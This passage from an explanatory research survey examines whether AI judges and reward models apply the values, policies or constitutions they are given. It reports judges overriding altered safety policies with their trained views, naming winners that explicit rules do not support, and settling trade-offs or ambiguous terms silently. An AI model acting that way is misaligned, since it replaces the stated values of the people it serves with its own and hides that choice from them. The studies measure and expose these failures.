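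The successful version is also limited by having to receive both answers together. When Jia and colleagues trained the model to score each answer separately, as SALMON does, its average on new topics fell from 95.6 to 71.1 per cent. They suggest that a preference for detailed answers makes sense mainly as a comparison, because there is no fixed standard for how much detail is enough. They also used the model to rank 12 chatbots for different users. Under a preference for concise answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and DeepSeek-R1 last, and under a preference for detail their order was reversed. They left using the model to train an assistant for future work.

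### Choosing the answer nearest a target

Some communities may prefer to state their values as numbers. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this that needs no training, called few-shot comparative regression. A language model receives the definition of one attribute, such as fairness, and scores all the available answers on it, giving a sentence of reasoning for each. The prompt also includes five scored examples chosen for their similarity to the question. The researchers repeat this for every attribute and pick the answer whose scores are closest to the target values.

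Closeness here means Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the answer's score and the target on each attribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the disability organisation's earlier targets were 0.9 for access and 0.6 for less traffic. Suppose the residents' association wants 0.4 for access and 0.9 for less traffic.

| Answer | Access | Less traffic | Distance from the organisation's target | Distance from the association's target |
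|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, taxis allowed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| B, no motor traffic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The organisation gets A and the association gets B from the same scores. The arithmetic could be repeated for a third community without using the language model again.

The distance rule penalises too much of an attribute as heavily as too little. An answer that scored 1.0 on access and 0.8 on less traffic would do better than A on both, yet it would be as far from the organisation's target as A is. This makes sense for an attribute such as length, but not for one that people want more of. The rule also gives every attribute the same weight, so a community cannot specify that access matters more than traffic. Adams and colleagues propose weights as future work.

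The researchers tested the method on two datasets. One contains chatbots' answers to moral questions, which annotators had linked to six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The other is HelpSteer2, with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and length. An answer counted as correct if the human scores placed it closest to the target. For comparison, they also described the target in a prompt and had the model pick an answer directly.

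| Dataset and model | Target described in a prompt (per cent correct) | Comparative regression (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral values, Llama 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral values, Llama 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Comparative regression did better every time, but guessing would get 50 per cent on HelpSteer2, so most of these results are modest. A much larger model improved results considerably on HelpSteer2 but hardly at all on moral values. The human labels may be part of the reason, since each moral score combines the judgements of only three crowdworkers, who often had different principles in mind. Even so, a community should not assume that a judge that scores answers well for detail will also score them well for loyalty.

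The method had a clearer advantage when the target was low on every attribute. Models that picked an answer directly tended to favour high-scoring answers whatever the target, while the distance rule did about equally well at both extremes.

### The cost of adding a value system

The designs differ in what they need for each verdict and in how much work it takes to evaluate, say, ten answers to one question.

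| Design | Input for a verdict | Work for ten answers | Change needed for a new value system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Principle, question, two answers | 45 comparisons to cover every pair | New text in the prompt |
| Standard reward model | Question, one answer | 10 short calls | New labels and retraining |
| SALMON | Principles, question, one answer | 10 short calls | New text in the input |
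| RewardAnything | Principle, question, all answers | 1 long call with reasoning | New text in the input |
| Customizable reward model | Criteria, question, two answers | 45 comparisons to cover every pair | New text in the input |
| Comparative regression | Attribute definitions, scored examples, all answers, target | 1 call per attribute | New target numbers, plus a definition and ideally examples for any new attribute |

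A judge's speed matters most in reinforcement learning, where it may have to score many thousands of answers. Comparative regression took 64 to 380 seconds per question on a single graphics card, while describing the target in a prompt took 6 to 13 seconds. Comparative regression is far too slow to use directly, but Adams and colleagues suggest that it could produce labels for training a faster reward model. A lack of scored examples is a smaller problem for a community, because leaving them out lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

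The designs also differ in how easily people can check a verdict. A standard reward model or SALMON returns only a number. RewardAnything and comparative regression give written reasons, but a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its score. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* uses a set of rules checked by a solver, a program for logical problems, and stores the derivation of each preference label used in training. With such a record, the disability organisation could find out which rule decided a comparison and object to that rule.

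The last column of the table covers only the judge. An assistant already trained with reinforcement learning does not change when its reward model gets a new principle, so the developer has to train it again. This can take fairly little data. Yu and colleagues used one new principle and 2,000 prompts, without collecting any preferences, to adjust how Qwen3-8B refuses requests. The resulting model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more often offered an alternative when it refused an unsafe one. Still, a city with 20 communities would need 20 such training runs and 20 models, unless the assistant also learned to take a value statement as input.

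Comparative regression avoids retraining because it selects from answers that already exist, so a new target takes effect immediately. But it can only choose the best of the answers it is given. If every answer about the car-free streets overlooks people who cannot walk far, the disability organisation will get one of those answers whatever target it sets.

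## Whether judges apply values other than their own

A judge may ignore the value statement it is given. If the disability organisation gets the verdict it wanted, the judge may have applied the organisation's statement, or it may have chosen the same answer without it. It is impossible to tell which from one verdict. The difference matters on questions where the members' view is unusual.

### What a fair test needs

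To measure whether a judge applies the values it is given, researchers have to keep the answers fixed and change only the value profile. They need to know the correct verdict under each profile. They also need to record the judge's verdict with no profile, because that reveals its own leaning.

Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs of answers about car-free streets. In every pair, one answer would allow taxis, as the disability organisation wants, and the other would ban them, as the residents' association wants. The table gives invented figures for how often each judge picks the answer that would allow taxis.

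| Judge | No profile | Organisation's profile | Association's profile | Correct across both profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores profiles | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 per cent |
| Partly follows profiles | 80 | 95 | 45 | 75 per cent |
| Fully follows profiles | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 per cent |

The judge that ignores profiles would be right 80 per cent of the time if researchers tested only the organisation's profile, but across both profiles it does no better than guessing. An average across profiles can still hide large differences between them. The judge that partly follows profiles is right 95 per cent of the time for the organisation but only 55 per cent for the association.

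Jia and colleagues' test with opposite criteria meets most of these conditions, but its criteria fit the answers unusually closely, whereas most of a real profile is irrelevant to the question.

A judge can go wrong with such a profile in three ways. It can miss the relevant value, perhaps because one sentence about taxis sits among 200 others. It can misread the value, for instance by taking "access" to mean more bus stops when the members meant cars. Or it can override the value and pick the answer its training favours, even though the profile clearly supports the other one. A shorter profile may help the judge find the value, and better wording may help it read the value correctly, but neither will do much to stop it from overriding the value. The wrong verdict looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need extra experiments to identify the cause.

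### Finding the relevant value in a long profile

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 165,888 combinations of a user profile and a pair of answers. They took the values in the profiles from the World Values Survey, which uses ten questions to place a person on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put quality of life first. The researchers chose 18 real respondents with varied views and turned about 200 of each person's survey answers into sentences. They then combined each person's values with 16 sets of style preferences (long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold), which gave 288 profiles.

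GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 24 questions that people had asked chatbots. One answer leaned towards a survey statement and the other leaned away from it, and neither mentioned the survey. GPT-4o also rewrote the answers in different styles. Most pairs of answers differed in values, and the rest differed only in style.

The researchers tested four prompted judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two trained reward models from Skywork. The best performer chose correctly 42 per cent of the time with no profile and about 75 per cent with the full profile. A judge could reach 75 per cent by applying the profile to half the pairs and guessing on the rest. When the prompt contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent.

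That comparison suggests that judges overlook the relevant statement when it appears among many others, but the 99 per cent is partly a result of how the conversations were selected. To make sure that the answers expressed the intended values, Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when it saw just the relevant statements. This removed the cases where a short profile was not enough. The 75 per cent is, if anything, also too high, because the filter left pairs in which the difference was clear, and real answers are often vaguer.

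OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba have since released successors to the four prompted judges, so the exact scores apply to an earlier generation of models. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off.

When given no profile, all six judges and reward models favoured answers that gave God little importance, expressed little national pride and put less weight on respect for authority. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Overall they fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the survey's map.

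This leaning had only a small effect once the judges received a profile. Accuracy was one or two percentage points higher for secular users than for traditional ones. If the judges had mostly been overriding profiles with their own secular views, accuracy for traditional users would probably have been much lower. The comparison is rough, because people the survey classes as traditional may hold secular views on some questions. Still, it suggests that missed values were a larger problem in this test than overridden ones.

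### When a policy contradicts the judge's training

A judge is more likely to override the values it is given where developers have trained it heavily to take one view, as they do with safety. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models built for safety checks. Each judge received a safety policy and a request that a user might send to a chatbot, and had to label the request safe or unsafe.

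Professional annotators had recorded whether each request concerned misinformation, self-harm, sex, child sexual abuse, or violence and hate, and whether it only sought or gave neutral information. The researchers could use these records to find the correct label under any policy based on the same categories. Their standard policy made neutral information safe for most subjects. They also wrote two altered policies. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sex unsafe. The other made every mention of any of the five subjects unsafe, including requests for support with self-harm.

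The main test used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Removing the standard policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. A judge can therefore do well on an ordinary safety benchmark without using the policy it receives, if that policy resembles what it learned in training. With the altered policies, the judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their labels, but they changed about 5 per cent.

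Alloula and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why. In the first, they told the judges that only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges correctly labelled over 95 per cent of texts about sport and other harmless subjects, so they could follow a strange definition when it did not conflict with their training. In the second, the researchers applied the sports policy to the original requests, all of which are safe under it. Most judges followed the policy, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, mislabelled between 15 and 45 per cent of the requests.

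In the other experiment, the researchers removed the idea of safety from the prompt and asked the judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2 by the same criteria. The judges changed their labels under the altered policies more than twice as often as before. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the judges had understood the definitions all along, but that what they had learned about safety kept them from applying those definitions.

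This is good evidence of overriding, but a judge that changes more labels does not always change the right ones. Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons between the two kinds of prompt, but in one it fell from 68 to 49 per cent, about the level of guessing, when the judges applied the strictest policy to requests shown with chatbots' answers. The two prompts also differed in more than their labels. The category version stated what belonged in each category, subject by subject, while the safety version defined levels of severity and then gave a general rule, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

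A developer might also want a judge to resist prompts that redefine what is safe. The judge would offer little protection if anyone could make instructions for self-harm acceptable by declaring them safe, and Alloula and colleagues note that developers may have made safety judges rigid on purpose. But a newsroom may need a chatbot that can write about violence, and many Arabic-speaking countries treat alcohol much more seriously than American companies' policies do. A rigid judge appears to apply these users' policies but still applies the developer's.

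The judges varied considerably in how likely they were to follow an altered policy. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most likely, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. This did not correlate with how well a judge agreed with human labels under the standard policy, so a developer cannot use that agreement to predict whether a judge will follow a different policy.

Judges can also favour a user's preferred style over the user's stated values. Ghate and colleagues tested six judges and reward models on pairs in which one answer matched the user's values but not their preferred style, while the other matched the style but not the values. When the prompt did not rank the two, all six favoured style, by about 33 percentage points on average. The user had asked for both, so either choice was partly consistent with the prompt, but few communities would accept an answer that contradicted their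 beliefs in a pleasant tone. Accuracy improved when the prompt ranked values and style, so a community that includes preferences about tone in its profile should state that its values take priority.

### Different readings of the same text

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's answers by a constitution that the answering models did not see. Each judge wrote a reflection on each of two answers, then compared them in both orders. If the judge's preference changed with the order, the researchers counted the result as a tie.

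In one experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku apply a constitution about universal kindness in the personas of 20 historical figures. The model and the constitution stayed the same, but the verdicts ranged from those of secular figures, such as Lenin and the physicist Richard Feynman, at one end to those of religious figures, such as Pope Francis, at the other.

None of these readings is plainly wrong, because people disagree about whether a remark shows real care or is only meant to look caring. A judge misreads a constitution only if it departs from what the constitution's authors meant, and a word such as "kindness" does not make that meaning clear. If two communities adopted the same text but read it differently, a judge would need to know whose reading to use.

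Chang and colleagues combine the verdicts instead of choosing between them. From the comparisons, they estimate how much trust each judge *i* places in each model *j*, written T_ij, with every judge's trust adding up to one. The final score t_j of model *j* is then

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij.

A model scores well if judges rate it highly, and a judge's ratings count for more if the judge itself scores well. The formula is circular, but it has a unique solution if the scores must add up to one. It assumes that a model which behaves more kindly is also better at recognising kindness. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for every trait, since a plain-spoken model may be no better at judging plain speech.

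The method suits a group that wants a common ranking, but it is less suitable for protecting a minority, because a judge with an unusual reading of the constitution loses influence if the other judges mark down its answers.

The ranking depended only modestly on which models took part. The researchers started with four models, which scored between 1424 and 1564 on a chess-style rating scale. Adding two more models changed none of the original four scores by more than 23 points. On the kindness constitution, the models disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with one another.

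Stability of this kind is less reassuring if the judges share a leaning than if their mistakes are unrelated. They may share one, since EVALUESTEER found a secular tendency in all six judges and reward models it tested. Adding a seventh judge with the same tendency would keep the ranking stable without making it fairer to a religious community.

Some misreadings come from a lack of knowledge and are easier to correct. Alloula and colleagues wrote a second set of 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which many of the judges had probably not met in training. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term improved the judges' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by about 10 per cent on average. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. But judges were less likely to change a label when the request used words common in training data.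 This could be a problem for a community that gives its own meaning to an ordinary word, such as "access".

### Numbers that carry their own meaning

Judges can also misread the scoring scale. In most rating systems 5 is good and 1 is bad, but a rubric can define them the other way round. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale for seven judges and left the rest of each rubric unchanged. They then subtracted the reversed scores from 6, so that a 1 for an excellent answer became a 5. A judge that followed the written definitions would give the same verdict under both scales.

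Judges do not always repeat their scores even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the ordinary rubric twice. To isolate the effect of the reversal, they subtracted the agreement between the ordinary and reversed scales from the agreement between the two ordinary runs. The table shows four judges' results, rounded to whole numbers, on a set of summaries rated from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Agreement, same scale twice (per cent) | Agreement, ordinary and reversed scale (per cent) | Effect of reversal (points) |
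|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 82 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 78 | 3 |

The repeated run shows that Gemma is a very consistent judge whose judgments change when the scale is reversed, while much of GPT-5.4's disagreement is ordinary variation. The reversed scale alone does not reveal this difference, because the two models look equally reliable on it. Across five datasets and seven judges, the effect of reversing the scale exceeded the researchers' threshold of two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases. Larger models were not necessarily better, since the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters did worse than the one with 27 billion on four of the five datasets.

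These datasets cover qualities such as coherence and correctness, so they do not show how often numbers distort judgments about values. The risk is clearest for methods that rely on numerical targets. Suppose a community wants little deference to authority, and a rubric gives a 5 to answers that show a lot of it. A judge that associates 5 with "good" may give high scores to the answers it prefers, however much deference they show. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring every answer on both scales and averaging the results, which doubles the work. Their findings also mean that categories 1 and 2 in the safety experiment may have been less neutral than they looked.

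### Judging for another culture

The two large tests of profiles and policies gave the judges written values. Developers often instead tell a judge to answer as a person from a particular country. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut with six models that can judge images: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones.

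The researchers made 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American and half with Chinese content, and wrote an opinion question about each. They give the example of convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality but which is a source of fresh, reliable meals in mainland China. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every item from 1 to 5. Annotators within each group agreed well, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated and differed by 1.77 points on average.

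Two sets of human ratings serve as known targets. The table shows how far the models' ratings were from each set, on average across all the ordinary prompts.

| Images | Distance from American annotators | Distance from Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American content | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese content | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Lee and colleagues found that leniency explains much of the models' apparent tendency to judge each country's images by that country's standards. The models rarely gave low ratings, with 1s and 2s making up only 6 to 16 per cent of the total. American annotators disliked many of the Chinese images and Chinese annotators mostly did not, so a judge that is lenient to everything will appear to share the Chinese view. American annotators rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones on average, compared with a difference of 0.16 points for the models.

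Telling a model whose view to take helped somewhat. The average error was 0.81 when the persona matched the culture of the image and 1.09 when it did not. But on Chinese images, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese annotators even when given an American persona. The persona's level of detail and the language of the prompt made almost no difference. The developer's country had a small effect of about a tenth of a point.

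The researchers then showed the models five other images with human ratings before each question, one for each score from 1 to 5. This should have helped if the models only needed to learn how the annotators used the scale, but the models did not give low ratings more often, and they gave more 5s. On a scale where −1 is the Chinese consensus and +1 the American one, the average verdict on Chinese images moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. It moved toward the Chinese consensus even when the example ratings came from American annotators.

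Lee and colleagues argue that the models have a cultural tilt as well as a reluctance to give low ratings, because the tilt remains after a persona partly corrects the reluctance. But on items that American annotators rated 2 or lower, even the strongest American persona gave such low ratings only 22 to 27 per cent of the time, so the remaining tilt could still be leniency. Ten annotators are also too few to represent two countries. The images came from an image generator, although a small check with 30 pairs of photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern.

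Either explanation leaves the same practical problem. A community that strongly disapproves of something needs a judge that can give very low scores, and naming a nationality in the prompt was not enough to produce one. The test does not show whether a written statement of what the annotators disliked, and why, would have worked better.

### Shorter profiles and explicit reasoning

Shortening a profile seems to help a judge find a relevant value but does little to make the judge prioritise it. The jump from 75 to over 99 per cent in EVALUESTEER supports the first point, though the filter exaggerates the jump. Ghate and colleagues also tried a profile with four statements about values, at least one of them relevant, and four about style. The judges still favoured style when the two conflicted. Judges also failed to apply the safety policies in Alloula and colleagues' experiments, even though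 these had only five categories.

If a language model does the shortening by picking the statements relevant to a question, it may drop the one that a member of the community would have thought decisive. A developer would have to test that selection step separately from the judge.

The evidence for asking the judge to reason in writing is more mixed. In EVALUESTEER, it raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy on values by five or six percentage points and Qwen-2.5-7B's by two to four, but did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's or Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A tight limit on output length may explain Gemini's result. The gains were smaller for style, which a judge can see without reasoning.

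One of the paper's cases shows how reasoning can help. A user's profile included a statement that God was not important in their life and another supporting traditional norms in raising children. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1-Mini picked an answer that affirmed religious faith. When it reasoned first, it mentioned both statements and picked the answer that recognised secular alternatives. It had distinguished the directly relevant statement about God from the one about raising children, which only vaguely suggested the opposite answer. Yu and colleagues' finding that their RewardAnything judge did worse without reasoning fits this explanation.

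There is less evidence that reasoning prevents overriding. Alloula and colleagues told their judges to answer without explanation, so their results may understate what the same models could do if allowed to reason first. Models trained to reason can also still be biased. Reversing the scale had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, in a test of factual and logical correctness, but it lowered the model's agreement by more than 15 percentage points on a ten-point scale for chat answers.

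### From the judge's errors to the trained model

Developers use reward models to choose among many answers, so judging most pairs correctly may not be enough. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four answers, each in a different style. For each answer, they wrote a request that only that answer fitted. In one set explaining armed robbery, a formal, very short answer fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, longer one fits a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers.

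The best reward model preferred the right answer in 70 per cent of pairs. The highest score for picking the right answer out of all four was 49 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones. For example, the second version of Skywork's Llama-based reward model got 68 per cent of pairs right, and the first got 65. These preferences concern style and appear in the request itself, so they should be easier to apply than a moral view that the judge has to find in a profile.

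*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences specific to one person. It starts from questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person who asked it wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover these points and another to avoid them. Human annotators scored the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs, and the second kind about 1.5.

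The highest accuracy of any reward model was 76 per cent, on the lifestyle questions. This figure does not measure how well the models apply a user's values, because they did not receive the user's profile in the main test. It is closer to the "no profile" column in the table about car-free streets. The models beat guessing because a person's preferences partly match most people's. Annotators also rated the answers that avoided the person's points as slightly less helpful in general. Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, and may have benefited from having written the answers.

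Ma and colleagues report that adding the raw profile made standard reward models less accurate, which they attribute to the models having learned only from questions and answers. A developer therefore cannot make an ordinary reward model value-conditioned just by pasting a profile into its input.

Ma and colleagues then used the reward models to select the best of several answers and to train a model by reinforcement learning. Reward models that ranked higher on their benchmark tended to produce answers that met users' needs better, and this correlation was stronger than for earlier benchmarks. This is evidence that a judge's accuracy carries over to the policy, but a test without profiles cannot show that following a profile carries over in the same way.

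The pattern of a judge's errors probably matters as much as their number. Suppose a judge gives the disability organisation the right verdict 75 per cent of the time, and its mistakes fall at random. A reward model trained on those verdicts would still score the right answer higher, by about 1.1 on the scale used earlier, and training would push the policy in the direction the organisation wanted. Now suppose the judge is right on every question about buses and benches but wrong on every question about taxis, and taxi questions are a quarter of the total. Its accuracy is still 75 per cent, but the reward model can learn the pattern, and the policy will then learn to argue against the organisation on the subject it cares about most. Judges that override a stated value are likely to make systematic errors like these, because their training biases them the same way each time the subject comes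 up.

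## What judges do when a constitution does not settle the case

Judges sometimes override a clear instruction, but in many cases the constitution doesn't give one. Suppose the disability organisation's members want both better access for people with limited mobility and less traffic, and their constitution has a principle for each. A resident asks about taxis in car-free streets, and one answer does better on access while the other does better on traffic. The judge has to choose between the answers even though the constitution does not rank the principles.

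### When the weights decide the verdict

Suppose the judge scores both answers perfectly. As in the earlier example, answer A, which allows taxis, gets 0.8 for access and 0.4 for less traffic. Answer B, which bans all motor traffic, gets 0.5 for access and 0.9 for less traffic. The judge can combine the scores by giving each principle a weight.

| Weight on access | Weight on less traffic | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
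|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | A |

If *w* is the weight on access, A's lead over B is 0.3*w* − 0.5(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 0.8*w* − 0.5. A wins when *w* is above 0.625 and B wins when it is below, and the constitution gives no reason to prefer one range over the other.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a verdict as supported only if every weighting that the constitution permits favours the same answer. Here A's lead can be anything from −0.5 to 0.3, depending on the weighting, so neither verdict is supported. If the constitution requires only that every principle count for something, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one principle and worse on none (the strict Pareto rule).

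When a constitution does not settle a case, a judge may still name a winner without stating the weights or other rule needed to reach that verdict. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's internal reasoning.

### How often principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to court judges, who have some discretion when the law does not settle a case. The paper sorts pairs of answers into three groups: consensus, where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other; conflict, where principles favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle favours either.

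In one study, GPT-4o applied each of 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI experiment separately to pairs of answers from two public safety datasets. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, but that share depends on the list of principles. Making principles narrower reduces conflict but leaves more cases that no principle covers. Adding principles covers more cases but probably creates more conflict, so a community cannot expect to remove the problem by writing a longer constitution.

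Buyl and colleagues then used the conflicts to work out which principles each annotator put first. In one dataset, the human annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views highest. GPT-4o ordered 35 per cent of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 53 per cent, about as many as a random ranking would. In the other dataset, GPT-4o differed on 25 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 16 per cent.

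These rankings rely on GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favours, and that decision may itself be a matter of judgement. Even so, they suggest that replacing human annotators with an AI judge can change which of a constitution's principles take priority, even when the text stays the same.

Reward models trained on the human labels came closer to the human order, differing on 14 to 21 per cent of pairs on the first dataset. But the language models that the researchers trained with those reward models did not learn the human priorities. Llama-3 8B differed from the human order on 69 per cent of pairs before this training and 71 per cent after it. The researchers measured this by asking the model which of two answers was better. It went against a consensus of the principles about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model may have handled the question badly, so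 the result is weak evidence about the answers it would write.

### Judges that know the rule and still pick a winner

A judge that picks a winner the rule does not support may have misread the answers, or read them correctly and then gone beyond the rule. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to distinguish these two causes. Its questions are simple, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger, and its five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges received only a list showing whether each criterion favoured A, B or neither, without the answers themselves.

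The prompt also gave the full rule. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to reply "underdetermined", and the prompt banned it from inferring weights or priorities or taking a majority vote. Six open models, running without a reasoning mode, got every one of the 2,855 pairs without a conflict right. On the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner at these rates:

| Judge | Unsupported winners (per cent of conflicts) |
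|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81 |

The researchers then swapped A and B. In 577 cases, a judge picked the same answer both times, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding that way. But these cases make up only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported verdicts in the original order. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the same letter in both orders, so it picked a different answer each time. Much of its high rate of unsupported verdicts therefore reflects position bias rather than a preference between criteria.

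Reasoning nearly eliminated this form of the problem. With reasoning switched on, three open models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, and they still named the right winner whenever there was one.

The rule helped only because someone had supplied it. Pan and colleagues next gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, the full text of the answers. It judged 200 conflicts in both orders, making 400 judgments. With the explicit rule, it never picked an unsupported winner. With a rubric that did not mention trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 judgments, and in 119 of those (29.8 per cent of the 400) it did not state the trade-off it had made. Its own scores showed a conflict every time. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

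A judge that skips over a trade-off between concision and completeness might also skip over one between liberty and safety, but this is an inference, since TradeoffBench contains no moral values. Judges might be more careful with an obvious moral conflict, or they might lean more strongly toward one side.

A smaller test used criteria closer to values. It took 23 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, on which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different answers. Even with the explicit rule against trade-offs, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. It followed the rule each time, but its scores for those answers showed no conflict. A ban on trade-offs therefore does not guarantee that a judge will leave a community's dilemmas undecided, because the judge may not score them as dilemmas.

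### Overall verdicts and separate scores

Developers might try to check a judge by asking it to score each principle separately and comparing those scores with its overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) turned this check into a measure called schematic adherence. The judges scored pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted formulas that predicted the verdict from the five scores, including some in which the criteria could interact, and calculated how much of the variation in verdicts the best formula left unexplained.

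| Judge | Unexplained variation (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60 to 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87 to 91 |

For most of these judges, the criterion scores only poorly explain why an answer won. Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part of the verdicts as judges departing from their own rubric. Some of it could instead come from judges following their instructions, because the prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should matter for the subject at hand. If a judge gave safety more weight in medical questions than in poetry, a single formula fitted to all the questions would count some of that difference as unexplained.

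Another weakness of the separate scores was that models whose answers ranked highly on one criterion almost always ranked highly on the others, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If a judge's score for access mostly reflects its overall rating of the answer, its scores will rarely show a conflict between access and traffic, and a rule for handling conflicts will rarely apply.

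### Principles with several reasonable meanings

Besides the weights of its rules, a constitution can leave open how to read each rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They tested the rules one at a time, so no rule could conflict with another. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. The judges tended to read rules broadly when given no instructions on interpretation, but the tendency varied with the model and the rule.

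Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found similar disagreement about OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. They had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 responses against it, and each pair of judges agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories made it factually inaccurate.

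Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide. They accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful, but they worry that its criteria can replace the user's while the result looks neutral. They also worry that the power to settle a disputed word moves from people who must answer for their decisions to the companies that build models. For example, if a judge decides that "access" means more buses, the disability organisation's members may never learn that it chose between meanings.

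### Whether the judge's own values fill the gap

Some of the evidence on what judges do comes from how models behave when values conflict. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as a request to promise a company's board large savings with no caveats. They had 12 models answer and scored how far each answer favoured either value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini tended to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritise efficiency.

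These models were answering users, not applying a constitution as judges, and their developers had trained them on different principles. The pattern shows that each model has priorities it could use when a constitution does not settle a case, and Buyl and colleagues' rankings suggest that models also apply their own priorities when they judge. The TradeoffBench results show that judges can also decide such cases by counting criteria or by the order of the answers. A community has reason to object in either case, but the remedy differs. Averaging over both orders reduces the effect of position, but repeating the judgment does not remove a consistent priority.

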